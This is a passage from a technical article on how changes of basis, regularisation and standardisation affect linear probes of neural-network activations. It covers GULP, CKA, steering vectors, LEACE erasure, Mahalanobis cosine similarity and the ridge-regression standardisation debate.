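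For one network in two bases, the theorem confirms the earlier result that only rotations and reflections preserve the ridge predictions for every target, apart from a common scale factor, which the normalisation removes. The theorem is more general than the earlier algebra because it doesn't assume that a linear map relates the two networks.

The paper also gives a formula for computing the distance, but the formula doesn't match the definition. The derivation replaces the largest average gap with the average of the largest gaps, which lets each input have its own worst target, so the formula gives only an upper bound on the distance. For the shear example with λ = 1, without the normalisation, the largest average gap is 0.22 but the formula gives 0.32. The theorem still holds, because both quantities are zero in the same cases.

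In the main experiment, Boix-Adserà and colleagues compared 37 image classifiers. They estimated the distances between networks from 10,000 images, trained ridge probes on 5000 images with random labels, and measured how much each pair of probes disagreed on 3000 test images. For each λ, the GULP distance with the same λ ranked the 666 pairs of networks by probe disagreement better than the older measures did. This mostly confirms the theory, since random labels are the case the formula describes best.

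A second, harder test used probes to predict people's ages from photographs. For probes with λ = 1 or 10⁻⁶, the GULP distance with the matching λ did far better than the older measures, but for those with λ = 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻², the best GULP distance did only about as well as two of the older measures.

GULP did not predict the behaviour of logistic probes better than the older measures did. This may be because logistic regression weights each example according to the probe's own probabilities, which GULP does not do. A simpler possible reason is that the experiment assigned labels of 0 and 1 at random and, according to the appendix, measured test accuracy. No probe can be expected to exceed 50% on random labels, so differences in accuracy between networks would mostly be noise. In either case, GULP failed only to predict the size of the differences, and penalised logistic probes still depend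 on the basis.

Harvey and colleagues show that the GULP formula amounts to their average over random labels, so it describes typical targets and not the worst one. They fit several other similarity measures into the same framework by choosing the weights that maximise

wᵀc − ½wᵀ(aC + bI)w,

which gives w = (aC + bI)⁻¹c. The number a penalises large scores, and b penalises large weights. Ridge regression has a = 1 and b = λ.

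| Similarity measure | a | b | Changes of basis that leave it unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | 1 | 0 | Every invertible map |
| GULP | 1 | λ | Rotations, reflections and, after normalisation, a common scale |
| Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) | 0 | Any positive number | Rotations, reflections and a common scale |
| Effective number of shared dimensions (ENSD) | 0 | tr(C²)/tr(C) | Rotations, reflections and a common scale |

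CCA and CKA are averages of how well the two networks' readouts agree, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A change of basis changes the penalty on weights but not the penalty on scores, so all the dependence on the basis comes from b, which controls the penalty on weights. For ENSD, the paper's table also divides b by the number of examples, but its equation doesn't, and only the equation gives the right value.

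In the opening example, the activations before and after the stretch by 10 have a CCA similarity of 1 but a CKA similarity of 0.71. A low CKA between two networks is therefore weak evidence that they carry different information. But a measure that ignores the basis entirely can miss useful differences. When Boix-Adserà and colleagues compared networks trained on handwritten digits, GULP distances with a λ of 10⁻⁶, which are close to CCA, mainly reflected the rank of the activations. Larger values of λ grouped the networks by depth.

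### A test for a particular probe

An average over random labels doesn't show how much the basis matters for one concept. A researcher can find out by refitting the probe in other bases:

1. Choose which changes of basis to allow. For a claim about what the network represents, these should be maps that its weights can absorb, such as any invertible matrix for value vectors, or a positive scale for each neuron in a ReLU layer.
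2. Draw about 20 of these matrices at each of several condition numbers, such as 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100.
3. Refit the probe in each new basis, with the same candidate values of λ, the same validation splits and the same solver.
4. Pull each probe back to the original basis and score the same held-out inputs.
5. Record the change in accuracy, the share of inputs whose predicted label flips, and the correlation between the old and new scores.
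6. Refit the probe in the original basis on resampled training sets, and record the same three numbers.

For value vectors, one way to draw a random matrix is to rotate the activations at random and then stretch the coordinates by factors spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to the condition number. A second rotation after the stretch would not affect a ridge probe, but it would affect a probe with an L1 penalty. For neurons, the matrix should be diagonal, with the stretch factors in random order. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, the test is mainly useful if the researcher rescales the activations before fitting, because otherwise a ridge probe with a well-chosen λ should pass almost automatically.

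At a condition number of 1, the ridge scores should match to within rounding error. A stronger check is to penalise w'ᵀAAᵀw' in the new basis, which should reproduce the original probe for every A. If it doesn't, the solver has probably not converged, and numerical error would look like an effect of the basis.

Two probes can have the same accuracy, or highly correlated scores, and still label many inputs differently. If both are 90% accurate but make their mistakes on different inputs, they can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs. If their scores are jointly normal with mean zero and the threshold is zero, the share of inputs they label differently is arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the scores. That share is 4.5% at a correlation of 0.99 and 10% at 0.95. These differences may not matter for a claim about overall accuracy, but they do matter for a monitor that has to decide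 about individual inputs.

The comparison with resampling shows whether an effect is large enough to matter. In one of Voita and Titov's experiments, changing only the random seed changed which of two ELMo layers had the higher accuracy. The first layer scored 97.48% and the second 97.31% with one seed, but 97.38% and 97.48% with another. If changing the basis shifted accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, it would add little to that uncertainty. Where possible, the researcher should draw new training sets of the original size from a larger pool. Sampling with replacement from the same examples includes only about 63% of them in each set, which can exaggerate the variation, and copies of one example can end up on both sides of a validation split.

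Uniformly rescaling the features only changes the regularisation strength needed, so choosing λ by cross-validation removes the effect as long as the candidates cover the new range. For the hundredfold growth in Llama's norm, the best λ might move by a factor of up to 10,000, which is four steps on a grid where each candidate is ten times the previous one. If the shift isn't a whole number of steps, a small difference remains.

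An uneven stretch changes the set of probes that cross-validation can choose from. In the opening example, varying λ in the original basis gives the probes

(1/(1 + λ), 1/(1 + λ)),

which always weight the two coordinates equally. After the stretch by 10, the pulled-back probes are

(100/(100 + λ), 1/(1 + λ)),

which weight the first coordinate more at every positive λ. The two paths meet only at the least-squares solution, as λ goes to zero, and at zero, as λ grows without limit. Cross-validation picks the best point on one path, but it can't move to the other. The new path may even contain a better probe, so a change in accuracy doesn't mean that the original fit was wrong.

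The condition number of a stretch applied to value vectors or ReLU neurons has no natural upper limit, because the weights can absorb any such stretch. With fewer examples than coordinates, a large enough stretch will usually change a ridge probe's predictions. Reporting the condition number at which the conclusion changes is therefore more informative than reporting whether the probe passed or failed. A conclusion that changes at a condition number of 3 depends heavily on the basis, while one that still holds at 100 is unlikely to be due to the units of a few neurons.

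## Comparing and interpreting probe directions

Researchers call both a probe's weight vector and a difference of class means "directions", but a change of basis affects the two differently. Suppose an invertible matrix A maps each activation h to Ah. The probe's weight vector w is a readout direction, whose dot product with an activation gives a score. It becomes A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A times w), which gives every input the same score as before. The difference of class means δ is an activation direction, a displacement between two points in activation space, so it transforms as activations do and becomes Aδ.

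The dot product of a readout direction w and an activation direction δ is the change in the score when an activation moves by δ. This product is the same in every basis, because (A⁻ᵀw)ᵀAδ = wᵀA⁻¹Aδ = wᵀδ, but the angle between w and δ depends on the basis.

For example, let the label y be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let h₂ be noise with variance 1, and let h₁ be the sum of y, h₂ and independent noise with variance 1. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so δ = (2, 0). With enough data, a least-squares probe has the weights w = (0.5, −0.5). The two weights are equally large even though h₂ is unrelated to the label, because subtracting h₂ removes part of the noise in h₁. The product wᵀδ is 1, and the angle between w and δ is 45 degrees. Stretching the first coordinate by a factor of 10 changes w to (0.05, −0.5) and δ to (20, 0). The product is still 1, but the angle is now 84 degrees.

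### Adding a direction to the activations

To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers often add a vector to its activations and see how the output changes. If they add the probe's weights, the result depends on the basis. Adding A⁻ᵀw to the new activations Ah has the same effect as adding

A⁻¹A⁻ᵀw = Mw

to h, where M = (AᵀA)⁻¹ is the metric from the ridge penalty. Adding the difference of means gives Ah + Aδ = A(h + δ), which is the same intervention as in the old basis.

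Suppose a later layer in the example computes 2h₁ + h₂. The table compares three vectors, each at the strength that raises the probe's score by 1, which is the average difference in score between the classes.

| Vector added | In the original units | Change in 2h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights, original basis | (1, −1) | +1 |
| Probe weights, after the stretch by 10 | (0.02, −1.98) | −1.94 |
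| Difference of class means, either basis | (2, 0) | +4 |

The first two rows use the same probe, but their interventions push the later layer in opposite directions. After the stretch, the intervention hardly changes h₁ and mostly moves the noise coordinate. The difference of means avoids this problem, but scaling it to unit length first makes the strength of the intervention depend on the basis.

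Marks and Tegmark compared the difference of means with the weights of a logistic probe, using true and false statements about what Spanish words mean. They scaled each vector so that adding it took the probe's score from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. An effect of 0 means the model's answers didn't change, and an effect of 1 means it labelled false statements true with the same confidence as true ones. With probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, the difference of means had an effect of 0.85 in LLaMA-2-13B, compared with 0.33 for the logistic weights. In LLaMA-2-70B, the effects were 0.81 and 0.61. Across both models, all five training sets and changes in both directions (false to true and true to false), the difference of means had the larger effect in 17 of 20 comparisons, even though the probes were about equally accurate on these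 statements.

These results fit the algebra but don't test it, because all the interventions used the same basis. Adding the weights could have worked well in the network's own basis, and in LLaMA-2-70B it often did.

EleutherAI's *diff in means* gives a theoretical reason to prefer the difference of means, δ. Suppose the network computes a linear score for the concept, with unknown weights β, and this score predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant would. Then, for the usual classification losses, βᵀδ > 0, so adding δ always raises the score. Any vector that isn't a positive multiple of δ would lower the score for some such β. The argument holds in any basis because the sign of βᵀδ doesn't depend on the basis. However, it doesn't guarantee a large effect, and it assumes that the network uses the concept linearly.

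### From Fisher's discriminant to the difference of means

As λ grows, a ridge probe turns from a direction that doesn't depend on the basis towards one that does. With labels of 1 and −1 and two classes of equal size, the covariance with the label is c = δ/2. If S is the average covariance matrix within the classes, then C = S + ¼δδᵀ, and the ridge equation (C + λI)w = c becomes

(S + λI)w = (½ − ¼δᵀw)δ.

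The bracket on the right is a positive number, so w points along (S + λI)⁻¹δ.

As λ goes to zero, this direction approaches S⁻¹δ, Fisher's linear discriminant, which maximises the separation between the class means relative to the spread within the classes. C⁻¹δ has the same direction, so Fisher's discriminant is the least-squares probe up to scale. It is basis-independent whenever S is invertible.

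As λ tends to infinity, λI dominates S and the probe's direction approaches δ. The probe then uses δ, an activation direction, as its readout. In the new basis the limiting direction is Aδ. Converted back to the original basis, this probe becomes AᵀAδ, which generally points in a different direction from δ.

The table shows the example along this path in the original basis and in the sheared basis with coordinates h₁ and h₁ + h₂. The AUROC values are calculated for normally distributed noise.

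| λ | Original basis: direction | AUROC | Sheared basis, pulled back: direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | (1, −1) | 0.92 | (1, −1) | 0.92 |
| 1 | (2, −1) | 0.90 | (1, 0) | 0.84 |
| 9 | (10, −1) | 0.85 | (19, 8) | 0.79 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0.84 | (2, 1) | 0.78 |

Penalised logistic regression also approaches the difference of means as λ grows. Marks and Tegmark prove that unpenalised logistic regression finds Fisher's direction if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and the data are unlimited.

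Their own "mass-mean" probes correspond to the two ends of the ridge path. One scores an input by δᵀS⁻¹h and the other by δᵀh, without the covariance correction. They test the corrected version on held-out examples from its own training dataset, and the uncorrected one on other datasets, where the covariance may differ. The transfer results for mass-mean probes therefore come from the basis-dependent version, while the interventions, which add the same δ, don't depend on the basis. Their probes use the residual stream of models with RMSNorm, where the changes of basis that the weights can absorb don't affect how δᵀh ranks the inputs. But a researcher who standardised the activations first could get different transfer results.

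### Converting weights into activation patterns

Brain imaging researchers have long wanted to read a decoder's weights as a map of where the brain processes something. The example shows that this can be misleading, since the weight on h₂ is as large as the weight on h₁. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) discusses when such readings are justified. It mentions a surgeon who needs to know where a function originates in order to decide where to remove tissue.

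Their method converts the weights into an activation pattern,

a = Cw.

Entry j of this pattern is the covariance between coordinate j and the probe's score. In the example, a = (1, 0), so the noise coordinate's entry is zero. For several probes, *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* gives the formula with an extra factor, the inverse covariance matrix of the scores. For a single probe, this factor only changes the length of the pattern.

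A change of basis turns C into ACAᵀ and w into A⁻ᵀw, so the pattern becomes ACAᵀA⁻ᵀw = ACw = Aa, transforming as an activation vector does. The conversion therefore turns a readout direction into an activation direction, which a researcher can add to activations. For an unpenalised least-squares probe on two equally common classes, the conversion gives half the difference of means, a = CC⁻¹δ/2 = δ/2.

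With a penalty, the pattern also depends on the basis used to fit the probe. For very large λ, fitting the example's probe in the original basis gives a pattern along (3, 1), and fitting it in the sheared basis gives one along (7, 3). Both patterns have a positive entry for the noise coordinate. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* justifies the conversion with a similar example, in which a feature made only of noise gets the same weight as an informative one. But that example assumes a perfect, unpenalised fit, while the study uses kernel ridge regression.

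Interpreting single entries of a pattern also requires meaningful coordinates. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses the size of each entry to measure how strongly a brain source is involved, which is reasonable because each source has a physical location. The coordinates of a residual stream have no comparable meaning, and rotating them would change which entries are large.

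### Erasing a concept

Another way to test whether a network uses a concept is to remove it from the activations. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that no linear predictor can do better than a constant, for any convex loss, exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. Many linear maps achieve this. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) chooses the one that changes the activations least on average. For centred activations and a yes-or-no concept, the formula reduces to

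r(h) = h − δ(wᵀh)/(wᵀδ), with w = C⁻¹δ.

The eraser r uses Fisher's readout to measure how much of the concept is present in a feature vector h, then subtracts that amount along the difference of means. Under a change of basis A, the readout and the difference of means each transform by their own rule, so the eraser in the new basis maps Ah to Ar(h). The eraser is therefore basis-independent.

Belrose and colleagues prove that the same map minimises the average squared change for every inner product, and that it is unique if C is invertible. Changing the basis only changes the inner product, so it can't change the map. If there are fewer examples than coordinates, the edits to the training activations are still unique, but the edits to new inputs outside the span of those activations again depend on the basis.

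An older approach projects the activations orthogonally to δ, which means using δ as the readout as well. In the example, this sets h₁ to zero, with a mean squared change of 3. LEACE replaces h₁ with h₂, which keeps the noise they share and reduces the mean squared change to 2. If the same data were written in the coordinates (h₁ − h₂, h₂), the orthogonal projection would set h₁ − h₂ to zero, which is the same edit LEACE makes. The older method's edit therefore depends on the basis, unlike LEACE's.

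The choice of eraser can make a large difference in practice. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the input to every block of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an orthogonal method. Removing random directions left it at 0.69. Belrose and colleagues conclude that using SAL alone would have exaggerated how much the models rely on parts of speech. They made these edits just after the normalisation step, where the next layer's weights can absorb a separate scale for each coordinate, so SAL's result could also differ between two networks with identical outputs. (SAL also lacks LEACE's correction for the mean, so its treatment of correlated features may not explain the whole gap.)

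The erasure may be incomplete even though it doesn't depend on the basis. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can have an informative AUROC even when the class means are equal, because AUROC depends on how the scores rank the examples.

### The ordinary cosine between two probes

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, for instance to check whether a model represents two kinds of lying in the same way. If the features change from x to Ax and the weights are adjusted to keep the scores the same, the inner product w₁ᵀw₂ becomes w₁ᵀMw₂, where M = (AᵀA)⁻¹. The cosine therefore generally changes unless A is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with uniform scaling. For example, the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Stretching the first feature coordinate by 10 turns them into (0.1, 1) and (0.1,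 −1), with a cosine of −0.98. Stretching the second coordinate instead gives +0.98. Depending on the basis, the probes can look unrelated, nearly opposite or nearly identical, even though each one gives every input the same score in all three cases.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, find the same problem in recommender systems. These systems learn a vector for each user and each item, and predict preferences from the product of the two. Multiplying one coordinate by 10 in every user vector and dividing it by 10 in every item vector leaves all predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between items. If the training penalty applies only to the product of the user and item matrices, training does not fix these scales. In one case, some choice of scales gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly zero.

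Penalising the two matrices separately makes the solution unique up to a rotation, so the cosines are unique too. But their values depend on the penalty, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

### Weighting the cosine by the covariance

The Mahalanobis cosine similarity between two probes u and v is

uᵀCv / √(uᵀCu · vᵀCv).

In a new basis, the numerator becomes (A⁻ᵀu)ᵀ(ACAᵀ)(A⁻ᵀv) = uᵀA⁻¹ACAᵀA⁻ᵀv = uᵀCv, and the same cancellation applies to both terms under the root, so the similarity does not depend on the basis. Since uᵀCv is the covariance between the two probes' scores, the similarity is the correlation between those scores. Comparing two activation directions, such as two differences of means, requires C⁻¹ in place of C.

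The value still depends on which data C comes from. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) take C from the data to which they want to transfer a probe. They follow up the finding in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that this similarity almost perfectly predicts how well a truthfulness probe works on another dataset.

Ying and colleagues trained a logistic probe on each of 24 datasets: ten on truthfulness, six on classifying gender and eight on general language tasks such as sentiment and question answering. For every pair of datasets within a domain, they split the target data in half, used one half to estimate C and train a reference probe, and measured the AUROC of the transferred probe on the other half. The table gives the R² of a straight-line fit of this AUROC against each of three versions of the cosine between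 the two probes.

| Model and datasets | Full covariance | Variances only | Ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.438 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.675 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general tasks | 0.936 | 0.002 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.438 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.717 | 0.656 |

The results for Llama-3.3-70B are from layer 33, and three other layers gave an R² of at least 0.96 with the full covariance. A cosine that uses only the variances is independent of the scale of each coordinate but not of rotations. It did about as badly as the ordinary cosine, so the correlations between coordinates are essential. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes look dissimilar by the ordinary cosine largely because noise dimensions dominate the inner product. Weights in directions with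 little variance hardly affect the scores, but the ordinary cosine counts them fully.

Ying and colleagues also explain the straight line. A short derivation uses the fact that a least-squares reference probe v satisfies Cv = c. Then uᵀCv = uᵀc, the covariance between the transferred probe's score and the target label, and the similarity equals

(correlation of u's score with the label) / (correlation of v's score with the label).

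If the reference probe separates the classes almost perfectly, the denominator is close to 1. Let s be the distance between the two classes' mean scores under u, divided by the standard deviation within a class. For balanced classes, the similarity is then about s/√(4 + s²), and for normally distributed scores the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At s = 1, 2 and 3, the similarity is 0.45, 0.71 and 0.83, while the AUROC is 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98. Both flatten at similar rates as s grows, so plotting AUROC against similarity gives points close to a line with a slope of 1/√π ≈ 0.56.

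Both quantities measure how well the transferred probe predicts the target labels, so the close fit is less surprising than it looks. The method also has limited practical use, because training the reference probe requires labelled target data, and a researcher who has those labels could compute the AUROC directly. Ying and colleagues acknowledge the need for labels and suggest that an unsupervised reference probe might remove it.

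The line also breaks down under several conditions:

- With the covariance within classes, S, in place of C, the R² for truthfulness falls from 0.98 to 0.83. This version is also basis-independent, so that property alone doesn't make a similarity a good predictor.
- With the difference of means as the reference probe, the R² is 0.79, since Cv = c no longer holds even approximately.
- In simulations where the share of one class ranges from 50% down to 0.4%, each level of imbalance has its own slope, and a single line has an R² of 0.84.
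- In simulations where even the best probe separates the classes poorly, the R² is 0.67.

### Comparing probes that depend on the basis

Comparing probes with a basis-independent measure doesn't remove the fit's dependence on the basis. In the example, a very heavily penalised ridge probe has a Mahalanobis cosine with Fisher's probe of 0.82 if fitted in the original basis and 0.69 if fitted in the sheared one. Converting both probes to another basis changes neither number. The numbers differ because the two fits produced different ridge probes.

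This problem probably affects Ying and colleagues' probes too. The team fitted them with scikit-learn, a software library whose logistic regression applies an L2 penalty by default. The residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B has 8192 coordinates, and half of the largest dataset is only about 4000 examples, so the data alone can't determine the weights. Refitting the probes after a stretch could change both their similarities and their AUROCs. The straight line would probably remain, since the closed form holds for any transferred probe, but individual probes could move along it, and a pair of datasets that seemed to share a truth direction might no longer seem to.

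## Scaling and standardising activations

Many researchers standardise activations before fitting a probe, by subtracting each coordinate's training mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the opening example, this would undo the stretch by 10, because both coordinates would have unit variance in either basis. But standardisation only corrects for the scale of each coordinate, and it makes the probe's predictions depend on how the activations are rotated, which they don't under plain ridge.

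### Four ways of rescaling

Centring makes a probe ignore any constant vector added to all the activations. A ridge probe with an unpenalised intercept does so without centring, but centring matters when the software penalises the intercept, as the liblinear solver does. Suppose a ridge probe with a penalised intercept has a single coordinate with variance 1, the label equals that coordinate minus its mean, and λ = 1. If the mean is 0, the weight is 0.5. If the mean is 10 and the researcher doesn't centre the data, the weight falls to 0.019, because offsetting the mean would take a large intercept. Centring removes no invariance, since the result is the same whether centring comes before or after applying A.

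Dividing every coordinate by the same number, √(tr(C)/d), brings the average variance to 1. This is equivalent to fitting the raw activations with a penalty strength of λ·tr(C)/d. Rotating the activations doesn't change the trace, so it still doesn't change the probe's predictions. Multiplying all the activations by a constant no longer changes them either. One value of λ therefore means roughly the same thing at layers whose activations differ in size. The disadvantage is that every coordinate affects the penalty on every other. In plain ridge, a coordinate that is uncorrelated with the label and with all the other coordinates has no influence on their weights. With this scaling, it increases the penalty on those weights if its variance is above average.

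Standardising each coordinate turns the penalty in the original units into

λ Σⱼ Cⱼⱼuⱼ²,

where Cⱼⱼ is the variance of coordinate j. Multiplying a coordinate by 10 multiplies its variance by 100 and divides its squared weight by 100, so the penalty stays the same. For a general change of basis A, the scores stay the same on every dataset only if

A diag(C) Aᵀ = diag(ACAᵀ)

for every C, where diag keeps the diagonal entries of a matrix and sets the others to zero. The left side therefore has to be diagonal. If C is diagonal, the entry of the left side in row i and column j is the sum of CₖₖAᵢₖAⱼₖ over k. For different i and j, this is zero for all possible variances only if no column of A has more than one non-zero entry. So A can reorder the coordinates and rescale each one, but it can't mix them.

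Scaling each example to unit length discards the length of each activation, so no probe can then tell (1, 0) from (3, 0). This scaling is not a linear map, and after it even unpenalised least squares depends on the basis, although rotations still don't matter. Suppose the training set contains (1, 0) and (1, 1) with the label 1, and their negatives with the label −1. On the raw activations, least squares gives the new input (1, −1) a score of 1 in every basis. After scaling to unit length, the score is 0.41, or 0.99 if the researcher first stretches the first coordinate by a factor of 10.

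There is still a reason to scale activations to unit length in a transformer with RMSNorm. RMSNorm rescales the residual stream in almost the same way before each attention layer or MLP, so the scaled activation is closer than the raw one to what the next layer receives.

| Scaling before a ridge fit | Penalty in the original units | Changes of basis that preserve the scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | λ‖u‖² | Rotations and reflections |
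| One factor for all coordinates | λ(tr(C)/d)‖u‖² | Rotations, reflections and a common scale |
| Standardising each coordinate | λ Σⱼ Cⱼⱼuⱼ² | Reordering coordinates and rescaling each one |
| Unit length for each example | No equivalent | Rotations, reflections and a common scale |

### A rotation that changes the standardised probe

Suppose h₁ and h₂ are uncorrelated, with variances of 9 and 1, and the label is h₁/3 + h₂, so that both contribute equally. Then C = diag(9, 1) and c = (3, 1). With λ = 1, standardised ridge gives the weights (0.167, 0.5) in the original units. These weights are half the least-squares weights, so the probe ranks all inputs correctly.

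Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees before standardising. Each new coordinate has a variance of 5, so standardising divides both by √5, and the penalty becomes 5λ‖u‖². The pulled-back probe is

u = (3/(9 + 5), 1/(1 + 5)) ≈ (0.214, 0.167).

The correlation between score and label falls from 1 to 0.86. The input (3, −2) scores −0.5 with the first probe and +0.31 with the second. Plain ridge gives it −0.1 in both bases.

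| Scaling before the fit, λ = 1 | Original basis | Rotated basis, pulled back |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.300, 0.500) | (0.300, 0.500) |
| One factor for all coordinates | (0.214, 0.167) | (0.214, 0.167) |
| Standardising each coordinate | (0.167, 0.500) | (0.214, 0.167) |

The two standardised probes point in different directions whatever positive λ is chosen for each. In the original basis, every value of λ gives a multiple of (1/3, 1), whereas in the rotated basis every positive λ gives h₁ a larger relative weight.

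After the rotation, standardising has the same effect as dividing every coordinate by the same factor, because the variances are equal. A random rotation in many dimensions makes the variances nearly equal too. Each new coordinate mixes all the old ones, so its variance ends up close to the average, tr(C)/d. The typical relative deviation is about √(2/k), where k = tr(C)²/tr(C²) measures how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. For k = 200, the deviation is about 10%.

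Apart from changing λ, standardising affects a ridge probe only to the extent that the variances of the activation coordinates are uneven in the basis used. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, the weights can absorb any rotation, so one network can have very uneven variances while another with identical outputs has nearly equal ones. Ridge probes on the two networks would give the same scores without standardising but different scores with it.

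### The dispute over standardising in 1980

Statisticians were already debating this in 1980, when Smith and Campbell criticised ridge regression partly on the ground that a linear transformation of a model doesn't change the model, and so shouldn't change its estimates. They also objected to treating correlated predictors as a sign of weak data, since a change of variables can turn high correlation into low variance. In the rotation example, for instance, the two coordinates are uncorrelated before the rotation and have a correlation of 0.8 after it, although the data are the same.

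Marquardt replied in *You Should Standardize the Predictor Variables in Your Regression Models* (1980). *On the practice of rescaling covariates* (Sardy, 2008) summarises two of Marquardt's reasons for standardising. First, standardised predictors have no units, so an analyst can compare their coefficients and use them to decide which predictors to drop. Second, the ridge penalty amounts to a prior with the same variance for every coefficient, which makes little sense if one predictor is in kilometres and another in kilograms.

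Marquardt's reasons for standardising and Sardy's proof that standardised estimates are invariant, which covers only changes of scale, are both reasonable answers to an objection about units. But Smith and Campbell's objection covered all linear transformations, and standardising makes the problem worse for rotations. Marquardt's reasons also apply less well to most activations than to the data he had in mind, because the coordinates of a residual stream have no units.

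According to *Anomalies in Ridge Regression* (Jensen and Ramirez, 2010), the convention of standardising features goes back to Marquardt's 1963 algorithm for nonlinear least squares, where he divided by standard deviations for convenience because gradient methods depend on scale. Hoerl and Kennard adopted the same form for ridge regression in 1970. Jensen and Ramirez object that a limit on the length of the standardised coefficients becomes a weighted limit in the original units, with weights that depend on usually irrelevant properties of the data.

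Jensen and Ramirez had also reported that ridge coefficients sometimes grow longer as the penalty increases. Kapat and Goel (2010), in *Anomalies in the Foundations of Ridge Regression*, showed that this can't happen if one measures the length in the basis used for the fit, but can easily happen in another basis. Take two standardised predictors with a correlation of 0.5, and let the label equal the second. Without a penalty, the weights are (0, 1). With λ = 0.5 they are (0.125, 0.625), so their length falls from 1 to 0.64. If the first predictor originally had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the second had 1, the weights in the original units are (1.25, 0.625), and their length has risen from 1 to 1.40. Jensen and Ramirez accepted most of the correction. For probes, this means that comparing the norms of two weight vectors is meaningless unless both are in the same units.

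Sardy also describes a case in which standardising is a mistake, even though it makes the fit scale-invariant. To smooth a noisy curve, one can write it as a sum of steps, one at each point where the curve could jump, and penalise the heights of the steps. A step in the middle of the curve divides the data evenly and so has a large variance, while a step near either end has a small one. Standardising therefore penalises a jump near the ends less than an equal jump in the middle, and the fitted curve wobbles near the ends. In Sardy's simulated example, this distortion raised the squared error by 30%.

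Sardy proposes multiplying each centred predictor by the standard error of its least-squares coefficient instead. The penalty becomes λ Σⱼ uⱼ²/(C⁻¹)ⱼⱼ, where 1/(C⁻¹)ⱼⱼ is the part of coordinate j's variance that the other coordinates can't predict. This avoids the problem with the steps, but the result still depends on rotations. In the rotation example, it gives (0.167, 0.5) in the original basis and (0.278, 0.357) in the rotated one.

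### Coordinates that are much larger than the rest

Standardising helps more clearly when a few coordinates vary far more than the others. Tsatsos (2026) standardises activations in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* so that no coordinate dominates merely because its values are large.

It matters whether the large coordinates vary, because centring removes any part that is constant across inputs, and what remains may be quite ordinary.

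If a large coordinate does vary, ridge hardly shrinks its weight, so the probe fits any chance correlation between that coordinate and the label. This is why the ridge probe in an earlier example was only 58% accurate. Standardising would have raised its accuracy to almost 100%.

A single dominant coordinate is especially harmful if the researcher scales all the activations by one factor. Let h₂ equal the label (1 or −1), and let h₁ be noise with a standard deviation of 100 and a chance correlation of 0.1 with the training labels. With λ = 1, plain ridge and standardised ridge are both almost 100% accurate on new inputs. Dividing by one factor lowers the accuracy to 50.1%, because h₁ supplies nearly all of the total variance and raises the effective penalty to about 5000. Searching over λ down to 0.0001 would fix this. The researcher could also divide by the square root of the median non-zero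 eigenvalue of C. Rotations don't change this value either, and a few large coordinates barely affect it.

Standardising has the opposite weakness, since it enlarges coordinates that hardly vary. If a neuron is active on just one of 200 training examples, its standardised value for that example is about 14, however weak the activation was. The probe can then fit that example's label with a small weight on this neuron, which adds little to the regularisation penalty.

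Whether standardising helps therefore depends on whether the useful coordinates have large variance. *Adaptive Scaling* (Li, Jing and colleagues, 2017) simulated both cases for the lasso (least squares with an L1 penalty), using eight independent features with variances from 3 to 6561. When the label depended on the four features with the largest variances, the lasso wrongly selected 3.75% of the irrelevant features without scaling and 30.5% after standardising. When the label depended on the four with the smallest variances, it wrongly selected 98.75% without scaling and 52.5% after standardising. In each case, the prediction errors with and without standardising differed by only about 3%. The paper is an unreviewed preprint and its data are very simple, but it suggests that scaling can have a large effect on which coordinates a probe uses and a small effect on how well it predicts.

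### Features that are usually off

Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, show that the right scaling also depends on the penalty. They study binary features, whose variance is q(1 − q), where q is the share of ones. Without scaling, a penalty shrinks the coefficient of a rare or very common feature more than that of a balanced feature, even if both have the same effect on the label.

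Removing this bias requires dividing each feature by its standard deviation for ridge and by its variance for the lasso. The table applies the formulas to a feature that has a true coefficient of 1 and is uncorrelated with the other features, with no noise and λ = 0.1.

| Divide the feature by | Lasso, 50% ones | Lasso, 99% ones | Ridge, 50% ones | Ridge, 99% ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
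| Its standard deviation | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Its variance | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The elastic net combines the L1 and L2 penalties, so no single scaling removes the bias. Larsson and Wallin instead weight each coefficient's two penalty terms by the variance of its feature.

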